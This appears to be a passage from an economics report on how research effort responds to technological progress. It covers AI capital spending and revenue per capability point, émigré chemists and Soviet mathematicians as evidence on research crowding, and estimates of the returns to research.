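Where the extra researchers come from makes little difference to a feedback loop within a single technology, but it matters a great deal for research as a whole, as it did when car firms moved from combustion engines to clean cars. Suppose a field employs 2 percent of all researchers, and a 1 percent improvement in its technology enlarges its workforce by 0.5 percent. If everyone who joins is new to research, the total number of researchers grows by 0.01 percent. If four out of five come from other fields, it grows by only 0.002 percent.

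Furman and Teodoridis also counted authors who appeared for the first time in their database of computer science and engineering papers. These authors are separate from the established researchers in their main comparison.

| Year | New authors with a motion-sensing paper | All new authors | Motion-sensing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,103 | 123,425 | 0.9% |
| 2009 | 1,188 | 121,742 | 1.0% |
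| 2010 (Kinect launched in November) | 1,502 | 153,739 | 1.0% |
| 2012 | 2,449 | 137,963 | 1.8% |
| 2014 | 2,985 | 122,250 | 2.4% |

Between 2009 and 2014 the number of new authors in motion sensing rose 2.5-fold, while the total across all topics hardly changed. The simplest explanation is that people who would have entered research anyway chose a different first topic. But the table can't rule out growth in the number of people entering research, because the total fluctuates too much. Motion sensing gained about 1,800 new authors a year, whereas the total rose by 32,000 in 2010 alone. Even if all 1,800 were additional researchers, the increase would be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

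A larger technological change offers better evidence. In *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science*, Aldighieri and Malpassi (2026) studied the first digital computers at 184 American research universities. Computers were so expensive that similar universities often got them years apart, depending on donations and grants. For example, New York University installed a UNIVAC I in 1952, while the University of Chicago got the same model in 1958. Until the late 1960s, most researchers could use only the computers at their own university, so Aldighieri and Malpassi could compare universities that had a computer with those still waiting for one.

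They also measured how much each subfield had relied on calculation by hand or by mechanical calculator in the early 1940s. In the physical and social sciences, a computer raised publications by about 31 percent in subfields that had relied heavily on calculation and by about 17 percent in those that had relied on it little. Output in the first group grew by about 12 percent relative to the second, reflecting a shift towards work that computers made easier. But both groups grew, so movement between topics within a university cannot explain the whole increase.

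The 17 percent still doesn't measure how much research effort grew, because computers let the same scientists finish calculations faster. Universities with computers may also have recruited scientists from those without, which would raise output at one university and lower it at another. Aldighieri and Malpassi's results show that a new tool can increase output broadly, but not how much of the increase came from extra researchers.

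Papers mentioning computers began to appear immediately after a university installed one, and reached about 10 percent of its output within a decade. Scientists could respond quickly partly because they already had problems waiting for a computer. Lewis Fry Richardson had described how to forecast the weather by calculation in 1922, but forecasters had no practical way to do it until Jule Charney and his colleagues used a digital computer in 1950. The supply of such problems could run out, like the drug firms' supply of shelved vaccines, so a second opening soon afterwards might get a slower response.

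Researchers also turned quickly to deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) collected AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and separated work on learning from work on robotics and on older systems that manipulate symbols. They found that papers on learning shifted rapidly towards applications, particularly after 2009, around when neural networks began to perform surprisingly well at tasks such as computer vision. Research on learning algorithms had been growing slowly and steadily outside the United States, while American researchers had been less consistent before 2009 and were catching up afterwards.

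Publication counts can't show how many of these authors were new to research and how many had changed methods or topics. A biologist who starts using neural networks to study cells adds a paper on deep learning, but total research may not have grown. Applying neural networks also doesn't necessarily improve them, though it can do so indirectly by increasing demand for better ones. Cockburn and colleagues describe how such a cycle can speed up innovation in many industries at once.

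The first response to an opening has to come mostly from existing researchers changing direction, because training new ones takes years. The Kinect newcomers switched within a year or so, faster than a university could have trained new PhDs. Total research grows only if the opening also leads to more students, more research jobs or longer hours. None of these studies measures that growth directly, so their estimates of how strongly a single field attracts researchers are poor guides to *e* for research as a whole.

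## How investment in AI has responded to AI progress

Since 2024, AI models have improved quickly, and the largest technology companies have nearly tripled their capital spending. Dividing growth in investment by growth in capability gives a rough measure of how strongly investment responds to AI progress. But investment and capability, like drug sales and drug trials, can rise together for several reasons.

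### Spending, revenue and chips

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. For scale, Cunningham and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

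Most of the computers behind these models belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. That quarter's spending also equalled 84 percent of their total for 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. The companies plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in all of 2026. A Turkish report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, gives $496.7 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4 billion in the same months of 2025. Fitzgerald's total for those months of 2026 is over $515 billion, probably because some counts include leased equipment. Auditors examine these companies' quarterly accounts less thoroughly than their annual ones, and the full-year plans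 are forecasts. The totals also include spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

OpenAI is a private company, so its figures are unaudited and come from executives and unnamed sources. Its chief financial officer put annualized revenue at about $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025 (Sherwood News, 2026). *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that annualized revenue was nearing $50 billion in September 2026. Annualized revenue combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so for a growing company it exceeds the money received over the past year. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times) reports actual revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times the figure a year earlier.

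Anthropic's figures are more reliable because it published a prospectus before selling shares to the public. US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but figures for part of a year can be unaudited. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists revenue of $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.6 billion a year earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so their totals aren't strictly comparable.

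Chip sales are harder to count because no authority collects data on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. In January 2026 it estimated that all AI chips sold by then had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

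### Growth per ECI point

OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by a factor of about 3.3 between 2024 and 2025, while the best ECI score rose by about 12 points. Each ECI point therefore came with about 10.5 percent more revenue (0.10 log points). In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a higher figure of about ten times the revenue for every 15 points, or 17 percent more revenue per point (0.15 log points).

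The same calculation works for other measures. The table assumes that the ECI rose by 14 points a year, except in the row for OpenAI's growth from 2024 to 2025.

| Measure | Change | Log points per ECI point | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of the four companies, full year | About $250 billion (2024) to $720–740 billion (2026) | 0.04 | 2026 is a forecast |
| Capital spending of the four companies, first nine months | $257 billion (2025) to $497 billion (2026) | 0.05 | Company accounts, unaudited |
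| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | 0.07 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | About $6 billion (2024) to over $20 billion (2025) | 0.10 | Company statement, unaudited |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | Over $20 billion (end of 2025) to $50 billion (November 2026) | 0.07 | Unnamed sources for 2026 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $386 million (2024) to $4.6 billion (2025) | 0.18 | Annual accounts in the prospectus |

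Anthropic started with very little revenue, which partly explains its high ratio. The ratios for capital spending are low partly because the four companies were already spending heavily on things other than AI. If $125 billion of their 2024 spending had nothing to do with AI and stayed constant, the AI part would have grown 4.8-fold by 2026, and the first ratio in the table would rise from 0.04 to 0.06.

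These ratios can be converted into the elasticity *e* from the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a 1 percent improvement in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by about 0.065 points. At 0.05 log points per ECI point, that improvement would raise capital spending by about 0.3 percent, so *e* would be about 0.3, close to the value for the medical product in the earlier example. The revenue ratios of 0.10 and 0.15 would give an *e* of about 0.65 to 1 if research budgets grew in proportion to revenue. All of these estimates assume that better AI caused the growth in spending and revenue.

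### Why these ratios are not elasticities

The ratios above only compare two rising trends. They don't hold everything else constant, as an elasticity would. If spending had tripled every year for reasons unrelated to AI, dividing that growth by the rise in the ECI would still have given a ratio of 0.08.

A real elasticity should stay roughly constant when the pace of progress changes, and the chip data allow a crude check. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. With a constant elasticity, chip purchases should also have started growing faster, but growth in the computing power sold per quarter slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. The natural log of that growth, divided by the ECI points gained per year, was about 0.22 in 2023, more than three times the later ratio. Epoch AI links the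 2023 surge to the arrival of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so companies may have been catching up after an unusually visible demonstration of what AI could do.

Investment also improves AI capabilities, since companies use new chips to train better models. This effect accounts for part of the apparent response of investment to progress.

Another problem with revenue is that it can grow without any new capability while customers are still discovering older models. If wider adoption alone would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 50 percent between 2024 and 2025, better models account for 2.2-fold growth instead of 3.3-fold, and the ratio drops from 0.10 to 0.07. Business decisions also affect revenue. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to aggressive price cuts, and ChatGPT now also earns money from advertising.

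### Budgets based on expectations

AI companies can spend far more than they earn if investors expect future models to be profitable. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, about three years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in a record share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It raised another $26 billion privately from companies including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom. Anthropic plans to spend some of the proceeds on computing, so part of that money may return to these companies as sales.

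Even the largest technology companies are spending cash almost as fast as their operations generate it. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' cash from operations grew by 24 percent to $498 billion, barely more than their capital spending, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!*. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left after capital spending. They have been issuing debt and selling shares to pay for the construction, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times.

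Anthropic is a partial exception. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by a rise in the company's valuation. Revenue covered nearly all of its running costs, leaving an operating loss of $693 million, or 4 percent of revenue, compared with 184 percent a year earlier. But the company has also committed to about $900.9 billion of future purchases and leases, almost all for computing, which it can afford only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

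When investors set budgets based on expectations, the release of a better model may bring in no extra money, because they had already invested in anticipation of it. Comparing yearly totals would then attribute that money to the wrong model.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how much a given improvement in capability adds to a company's budget, whether through revenue or fundraising. They ask for frequent revenue figures and credible estimates of how changes in capability affect a company's cost of raising money, through debt or shares. Investors who are impressed by a new model accept a smaller share of the company for the same money. To isolate that effect, economists would need to know how good investors had expected the model to be, since only the surprise should change the price. Such a study is more practical now that Anthropic's shares trade daily than when its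 valuation changed only with each funding round.

OpenAI's disappointing GPT-6.2 comes close to the kind of surprise such a study would need. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The Journal's unnamed sources largely blamed the model's lackluster debut. The news contributed to a fall in technology shares, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. A shortfall of nearly 20 percent is a large response to one weak release, but converting it into a response per ECI point would require knowing how capable OpenAI had expected the model to be.

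### When the money goes away

Investors had become more cautious even before that news. OpenAI originally wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Amid growing doubts that spending on AI infrastructure was sustainable, it later cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion. It also accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is still 47 percent higher than in March.

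Governments have made much deeper cuts before. In the 1950s and early 1960s, US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation, mainly to read Russian scientific papers. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. It also found no shortage of human translators, so even a better system would have met a limited need. The committee recommended continuing research in computational linguistics, but American funding for machine translation collapsed and stayed low for more than a decade.

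Britain's Science Research Council also withdrew most of its support for AI after commissioning a review from the mathematician James Lighthill, published in 1973. Lighthill concluded that the field had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones, where the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. After the cuts, AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a response to Japan's plans for advanced computers.

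Both cuts came after the technology had improved, but by less than its funders expected. Translation programs were better in 1966 than in 1956, and robots were better in 1973 than in 1963. In the equation *E* = *ZA<sup>e</sup>*, with a positive *e*, effort (*E*) can fall while the technology (*A*) improves only if *Z*, which stands for all other influences, falls enough to outweigh the improvement. It may be more realistic to assume that funders respond to progress relative to what they expected, in which case a technology could improve steadily and still lose its funding.

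These cases don't show how strongly investment responded to progress in numerical terms, because nobody measured AI capabilities on a common scale at the time. A few public agencies also paid for most of the research then, so a single report could greatly reduce funding. Today's AI companies have many more investors, but they watch the same models and revenue figures and could lose confidence at the same time.

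### Turning money into computing power

Money adds to research only after a company has spent it on something useful, which can take years. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time of its prospectus and still had $131 billion on hand. Only about $70.7 billion of its $900.9 billion in commitments falls due within a year. Using fundraising to measure research effort would therefore greatly overstate how much that effort has grown so far. Some of the computing Anthropic buys will also serve customers instead of researchers.

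Chip makers and builders can't always supply what companies are willing to pay for. In October 2026 Microsoft lowered its spending plans by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity. If the supply of chips were fixed, extra money would only raise their price, just as a larger research budget can go to higher wages.

The supply of computing power has so far expanded, with the amount sold per quarter growing 2.5-fold a year. The four companies' capital spending grew 1.9-fold in the latest year. If their spending is a fair guide to the whole market, each dollar bought about 30 percent more computing power than a year earlier. Better chips explain part of this. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google's AI chips that Broadcom shipped rose about 65 percent, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. Epoch AI sees some signs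 that overall growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Chips also need electricity and data centres. The stock of AI chips in January 2026 required more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Local opposition ended at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years, about 12 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone, so cancellations have probably slowed the expansion only a little.

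In formal models of the economic loop, such as the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), higher output finances further research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that output may not grow fast enough to sustain this. If the four companies' capital spending kept growing by 93 percent a year, it would exceed the current size of the US economy within six years. Unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth before then, spending growth has to slow, even if the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year.

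## What extra researchers add in the short run

How much extra researchers speed up progress in the short run depends on the crowding parameter, λ. Because progress also attracts researchers, economists estimating λ have to isolate the progress that researchers cause. Their best evidence comes from events that changed the number of researchers in a field for reasons unrelated to its prospects, such as the flight of chemists from Nazi Germany. The measured effects range from large gains to almost no change.

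### Reverse causation and how to avoid it

Suppose the true λ is 0.5 and a new instrument lets a field's existing researchers make progress twice as fast. Excitement about the instrument doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies progress by another 1.41, so the field moves 2.83 times as fast. An economist who doesn't know about the instrument would attribute the whole speedup to the extra researchers and estimate λ at 1.5, three times its true value. Economists call this problem reverse causation. It can also affect data on software such as chess engines, where progress may attract programmers.

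The error can go the other way too. If a disease turns out harder to treat than expected, progress might halve, and a government might respond by doubling the number of researchers. Progress would then be 0.71 times its original rate. The same calculation would give a λ of −0.5, as if the extra researchers had slowed the field down.

As in the studies of drug markets, the solution is to find a change in headcount or funding that comes from outside the field. Suppose a political crisis abroad doubles the number of researchers in one field but not in a similar one, while better computers speed up both by 10 percent. Progress rises by a factor of 1.56 in the first field and 1.10 in the second. Dividing 1.56 by 1.10 removes the effect of the computers and leaves 1.41, which gives the correct λ of 0.5.

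### Chemists who fled Nazi Germany

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered public institutions to dismiss their Jewish employees. By 1941, German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 of their 535 chemistry professors and lecturers, 26 of whom found work in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares 60 fields in which these émigrés held US patents with 106 fields in which only other German chemists did. It counts patents by American inventors and leaves out the émigrés' own.

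Before the dismissals, Americans took out an average of 149 patents a year in each émigré field and 218 in each comparison field. Afterwards the averages were 287 and 249. Controlling for influences such as the age of each field and patenting by other foreigners, Moser and her colleagues attribute about 75 extra patents a year in each émigré field to the émigrés, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison fields.

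This estimate could still be biased if the émigrés moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and her colleagues therefore made a second estimate based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to consider their prospects in America. The effect rises to 71 percent. One possible reason is that anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because it thought he looked too Jewish. Allowing for each field's earlier trend makes both estimates less certain, and many of the year-by-year effects are no longer statistically significant.

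Twenty-six people could not have produced an increase this large on their own. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 fields add up to about 4,500 a year, or more than 170 per émigré. The true number is lower because a patent can belong to several fields, but the émigrés together peaked at only about 10 patents a year. The professors were probably part of a larger movement. At least 34 younger German chemists also came to the United States, and they patented in the same fields.

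Americans who were already inventing in these fields did not become more productive. Those with more of their patents in émigré fields were, if anything, slightly less likely to patent after 1933. The growth came from newcomers, as each émigré field gained 58 extra American inventors a year, equal to 35 percent of the usual number of entrants in the comparison fields. About three-quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 fields, so most had not moved from one area of chemistry to another.

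The effect also built up slowly, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s, when many of the émigrés were retiring. It therefore includes decades of attracting and training people as well as the immediate effect of extra researchers. Patents and entrants both rose by about a third, but this is weak evidence that λ is close to 1. Moser and colleagues count people as entrants only once they have a patent, so the two figures would tend to rise together whatever the value of λ.

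### Soviet mathematicians and a fixed number of jobs

For most of the Soviet period, the authorities controlled mathematicians' travel, letters and foreign publications. Isolated from the West, Soviet mathematics developed its own specialties. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, including 336 to the United States.

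Hardly anyone had expected the Soviet Union to collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their specialties with Soviet competition in mind. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans who worked on typically Soviet topics with Americans who did not. They measured overlap on a scale from 0, for a mathematician whose papers were unrelated to Soviet mathematics, to 1, for one whose papers had the same mix of topics.

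They found that going from an overlap of 0 to 1 reduced a mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year after 1992, or about 2.2 papers by 2008. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in that period. But few mathematicians came close to an overlap of 1. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students after 1992, the average was 0.09, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers, or 3 percent.

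Borjas and Doran also estimated how many papers Americans would have published if the Soviets had not come. They used two methods, covering different periods.

| Period | Predicted papers per year without the émigrés | Actual papers by Americans | Papers by émigrés | Actual total minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −236 (standard error 190) |
| 1992–2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +284 (standard error 167) |

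Neither difference is statistically significant. On these estimates, the émigrés' papers mostly replaced papers that Americans would otherwise have written.

The predictions are not very accurate, however. The first method predicts 901 papers a year for the Americans with the least overlap, whom the émigrés should hardly have affected, but these Americans published 1,253. That error is larger than the difference between the predicted and actual totals, so the émigrés may have increased or reduced total output by several percent without it showing up in this comparison.

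Displacement is still a plausible explanation, because the number of research jobs barely changed. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates at American mathematics departments that awarded PhDs grew from 6,008 to 6,147. At the 82 leading departments, it fell from 3,740 to 3,613. The émigrés were strong candidates for these jobs, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008. American mathematicians whose work overlapped with the émigrés' were more likely to change institutions, and junior mathematicians were the most affected. Unemployment among new American mathematics PhDs had already reached 12 percent in 1991, partly because of competition from recent immigrants.

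The supply of mathematicians therefore grew much more than the amount of paid research. An influx that mainly changes who holds existing jobs is a poor test of λ. Chemists probably had more room to expand because companies as well as universities could hire them. Arnold Weissberger, for example, patented his inventions for Eastman Kodak. The government can also grant any number of patents, whereas journals have limited space.

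The two studies also count different people. Borjas and Doran's totals cover the émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990, but leave out later newcomers. In chemistry, newcomers produced the growth. Established researchers did not benefit in either field, and newcomers to mathematics don't seem to have made up for this. Students with a Soviet adviser published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students, but only 3 percent of students had one. Students of Americans who worked on typically Soviet topics published less than before, and Borjas and Doran estimate that the overall effect on students was probably negative.

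Competition to publish in journals may limit output, as well as competition for jobs. Across countries, mathematicians who worked on Soviet topics lost more output where more émigrés arrived, as competition for jobs would predict. They also lost more in countries whose mathematicians published in more international journals, where they faced competition regardless of where the Soviet mathematicians lived. In the ten countries with the most mathematicians, these two factors account for 74 to 81 percent of the differences between countries. Ten countries are too few for a reliable test, and the share falls to between 17 and 37 percent in a sample of 26 countries.

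### What happens when researchers leave

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared how departments in Germany were affected by the dismissals of scientists and by Allied bombing in the Second World War. When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its research output fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and the decline lasted. Losing 10 percent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered.

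People therefore mattered about four times as much as facilities in these departments. But the size of a standard deviation depends on how much departments differ, and we can't convert these results into an elasticity without knowing that size.

Waldinger's related studies, as Moser and colleagues describe them, suggest that departments suffered for so long because they hired weaker replacements. The scientists who stayed did not publish less after losing their colleagues, although the doctoral students of dismissed professors did suffer. Research that Borjas and Doran cite also finds that a leading scientist's coauthors become much less productive after the scientist dies. A good researcher thus seems to help students and close collaborators more than other colleagues in the same department.

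Facilities may matter more in some kinds of science than Waldinger's results suggest. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment produced substantially less research for a long time afterwards. Where such equipment is scarce, hiring more researchers without buying more equipment would add less to progress.

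### Grants and local clusters

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to test whether public research displaces private research, as the émigrés displaced American mathematicians. The NIH's rigid rules for reviewing applications sometimes give one research area more money than another for reasons unrelated to its promise. Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. An earlier estimate, in NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), was 3.1 patents.

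Ouellette (2018) reports in *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* that public money did not measurably crowd out private patenting. In mathematics, by contrast, new researchers competed for a nearly fixed number of jobs.

Patents per dollar can't be compared directly with λ, because λ is an elasticity and so depends on how much funding and patenting there was to begin with. If an area received $100 million and led to 50 private patents, an extra $10 million that led to 2.3 more patents would raise funding by 10 percent and patents by 4.6 percent, an elasticity of 0.46. If the same initial funding had led to 200 patents, the elasticity would be only 0.12. Patents also leave out much of what medical research produces.

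Researchers may also benefit from having more people in their field nearby. Enrico Moretti reported in 2021 that American inventors, including those in computer science, produced more patents after moving to a city with a larger cluster in their field. He also found that when Kodak's decline shrank the cluster in Rochester, New York, local inventors who did not work on photography became less productive too, even though digital cameras had no direct effect on their fields.

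If each inventor becomes more productive as a cluster grows, doubling the cluster more than doubles its output, so λ for a single city would be above 1. But λ for the whole field could still be below 1, because inventors in different cities can duplicate one another's work. A city can also grow by attracting inventors from other cities, whose clusters then shrink.

### From more money to more research

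Research effort usually rises by less than the research budget, even when the budget rises for unrelated reasons. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee argued that a significant part of US government research spending goes into higher pay for scientists and engineers. Their number can't grow quickly, so employers with larger budgets bid up their wages. This can also make research more expensive for companies that receive no public money.

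The size of this leak depends on how strongly the number of researchers responds to pay. Call that elasticity *s*. If wages rise by 1 percent, the number of researchers rises by *s* percent, and total spending on them rises by about 1 + *s* percent. A 1 percent larger budget therefore increases the number of researchers by

$$\frac{s}{1+s}\ \text{percent}$$

The share of the increase that pays for extra researchers rather than higher wages is a third at *s* = 0.5 and two-thirds at *s* = 2. Since training a scientist takes years, *s* is probably lower right after a budget increase than a decade later.

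Economists can correct for this by dividing spending by researchers' wages, as the definition of *E* does. But this may not be enough, because people who join a growing field may be less productive than those already in it. Erdil and colleagues credit this argument to a 2023 paper by Ekerdt and Wu. If the most able candidates become researchers first, expanding the field means hiring less able ones.

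In an invented example, a field with 100 researchers hires 100 more, each 60 percent as productive as the originals, so effective effort rises by 60 percent. If the true λ is 0.5, progress rises by 26 percent. An economist who counted only the number of researchers would think effort had doubled and would estimate λ at 0.34. Part of what looked like crowding would be a decline in average ability.

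New researchers can also be more productive than the existing ones. Borjas and Doran's data included about one Soviet émigré for every 100 American mathematicians, but the émigrés wrote about 4 percent of the two groups' papers between 1992 and 1999.

These losses multiply. If half of a budget increase goes into higher wages, the extra researchers are 70 percent as productive as the existing ones, and λ is 0.5, then the elasticity of progress to spending is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175. A 10 percent larger budget would speed up progress by less than 2 percent, even though every extra researcher contributed something useful.

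### Duplication and the size of λ

Each extra researcher may add less than the one before, even if all are equally able. Suppose a field has 100 equally promising ideas to test this year, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. Ten researchers will test about 9.6 different ideas on average, because they rarely overlap. A hundred researchers will test about 63, and a thousand will test nearly all 100.

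The first tenfold increase therefore multiplies progress by 6.6 (a λ of 0.82), and the second by only 1.6 (a λ of 0.20). In this example, λ falls as the field becomes more crowded. Better coordination would raise it, since 100 researchers who divided the ideas among themselves could test all of them. The example exaggerates the waste, because a second attempt can correct errors or succeed where the first failed. Even so, the races between structural biologists described earlier show that real teams do duplicate work, and do so more often on promising problems.

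In 2020 Sequeira and Neves combined many published estimates of how research output responds to research effort. Erdil and colleagues summarise the result as fairly strong diminishing returns, meaning that λ is well below 1. The effect of a large increase in headcount depends on how far below 1 it is.

| λ | Rate of progress with 10 times as many researchers | Progress per researcher compared with before | Increase in researchers needed to double the rate of progress |
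|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times as fast | 16% | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as fast | 32% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 10 times as fast | 100% | 2-fold |

If a technology were improving by 2 percent a year, ten times as many researchers would raise the rate to 3.2 percent at a λ of 0.2, 6.3 percent at 0.5 and 20 percent at 1. These are immediate effects, before depletion starts to slow progress.

Published estimates of λ may be too low because research effort is hard to measure. Economists often measure it by counting patents, but a change in patent law can raise or lower the count without any change in the amount of research. Progress won't respond to that change in the count, so research will seem less productive than it is. Erdil and colleagues find that often no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. Data on a field's effort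 and progress are often too poor to show what researchers contribute, so this result doesn't mean that they contribute nothing.

Comparisons of whole countries and universities give more mixed results. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) reviewed eight studies of what happens to research output when all inputs, including equipment, increase together. The two that compared countries found mostly increasing returns, meaning that a country with twice the inputs produced more than twice the output. One of them, on economics research, found increasing returns in every country in its sample except the United States. Studies of universities found increasing, constant or decreasing returns, depending on the sample.

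These results could still be consistent with a λ below 1. Doubling the equipment along with the staff removes one bottleneck that extra researchers would otherwise face. A country can also avoid duplicating work within its borders while repeating what other countries have done. Larger research systems may differ in other ways, and none of these comparisons uses an outside shock to separate the effect of size from those differences. Most of the studies also compare each university or country with the most efficient ones in the sample, which is sensitive to measurement errors. AI Impacts calls its conclusions preliminary.

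All of these studies count papers, citations or patents, but a paper contributes to progress only if other researchers notice it. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans found that in fields publishing very large numbers of papers each year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already famous, and new papers rarely join the most-cited. One explanation is that researchers can read only so much, so they rely on well-known work and overlook new ideas. Borjas and Doran suggest that good mathematics papers may similarly have gone unread after the Soviets arrived.

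If limited attention is the cause, a field could publish ten times as many papers while its main ideas changed more slowly than before. λ would then be much lower for progress than for the number of papers. But field size did not vary at random in Chu and Evans's data. Large fields may also rely on older papers because they have settled their basic questions, and citations are an imperfect record of which ideas researchers use.

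## How much progress accumulated research effort has bought across industries

The crowding parameter, λ, describes what extra researchers add this year. Over decades, depletion also matters, because each improvement can make the next one harder. The returns to research, *r*, combine both effects, and economists can estimate *r* without separating the two. Their estimates run from below 0.2 for corn to about 5 for computer chips. Estimates for the whole US economy are near 0.3, though critics doubt the measures of research and progress behind that figure.

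### Dividing one growth rate by the other

On the steady path the technology grows at *r* times the growth rate of effort, so the simplest estimate of *r* is one growth rate divided by the other. For a whole economy, the usual measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labor and capital that produced it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, assembled the best-known data for this calculation. From their figures, Erdil and colleagues calculate that between 1948 and 2014 US TFP grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives

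$$r \approx \frac{g_A}{g_E} = \frac{1.41}{5.15} \approx 0.27$$

Over those 66 years TFP rose about 2.5-fold while research effort rose almost 30-fold. If the same ratio held in future, doubling research effort would eventually raise TFP by 21 percent, and doubling TFP would take about 13 times as many researchers.

The division is exact only when growth is steady, but Erdil and colleagues show that it also works well when growth is unsteady, provided that effort keeps rising and λ is large.

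In a young field, dividing the growth rate of progress by that of research effort can make research look almost twice as productive as it will turn out to be. Suppose that a field's true *r* is 0.5 and its research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Its long-run growth rate is then 2 percent, but it starts out growing at 4 percent. Applied to average growth over the first twenty years, this method would estimate *r* at 0.77 if λ were 1 and at 0.92 if λ were 0.25.

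### Counting researchers by their wages

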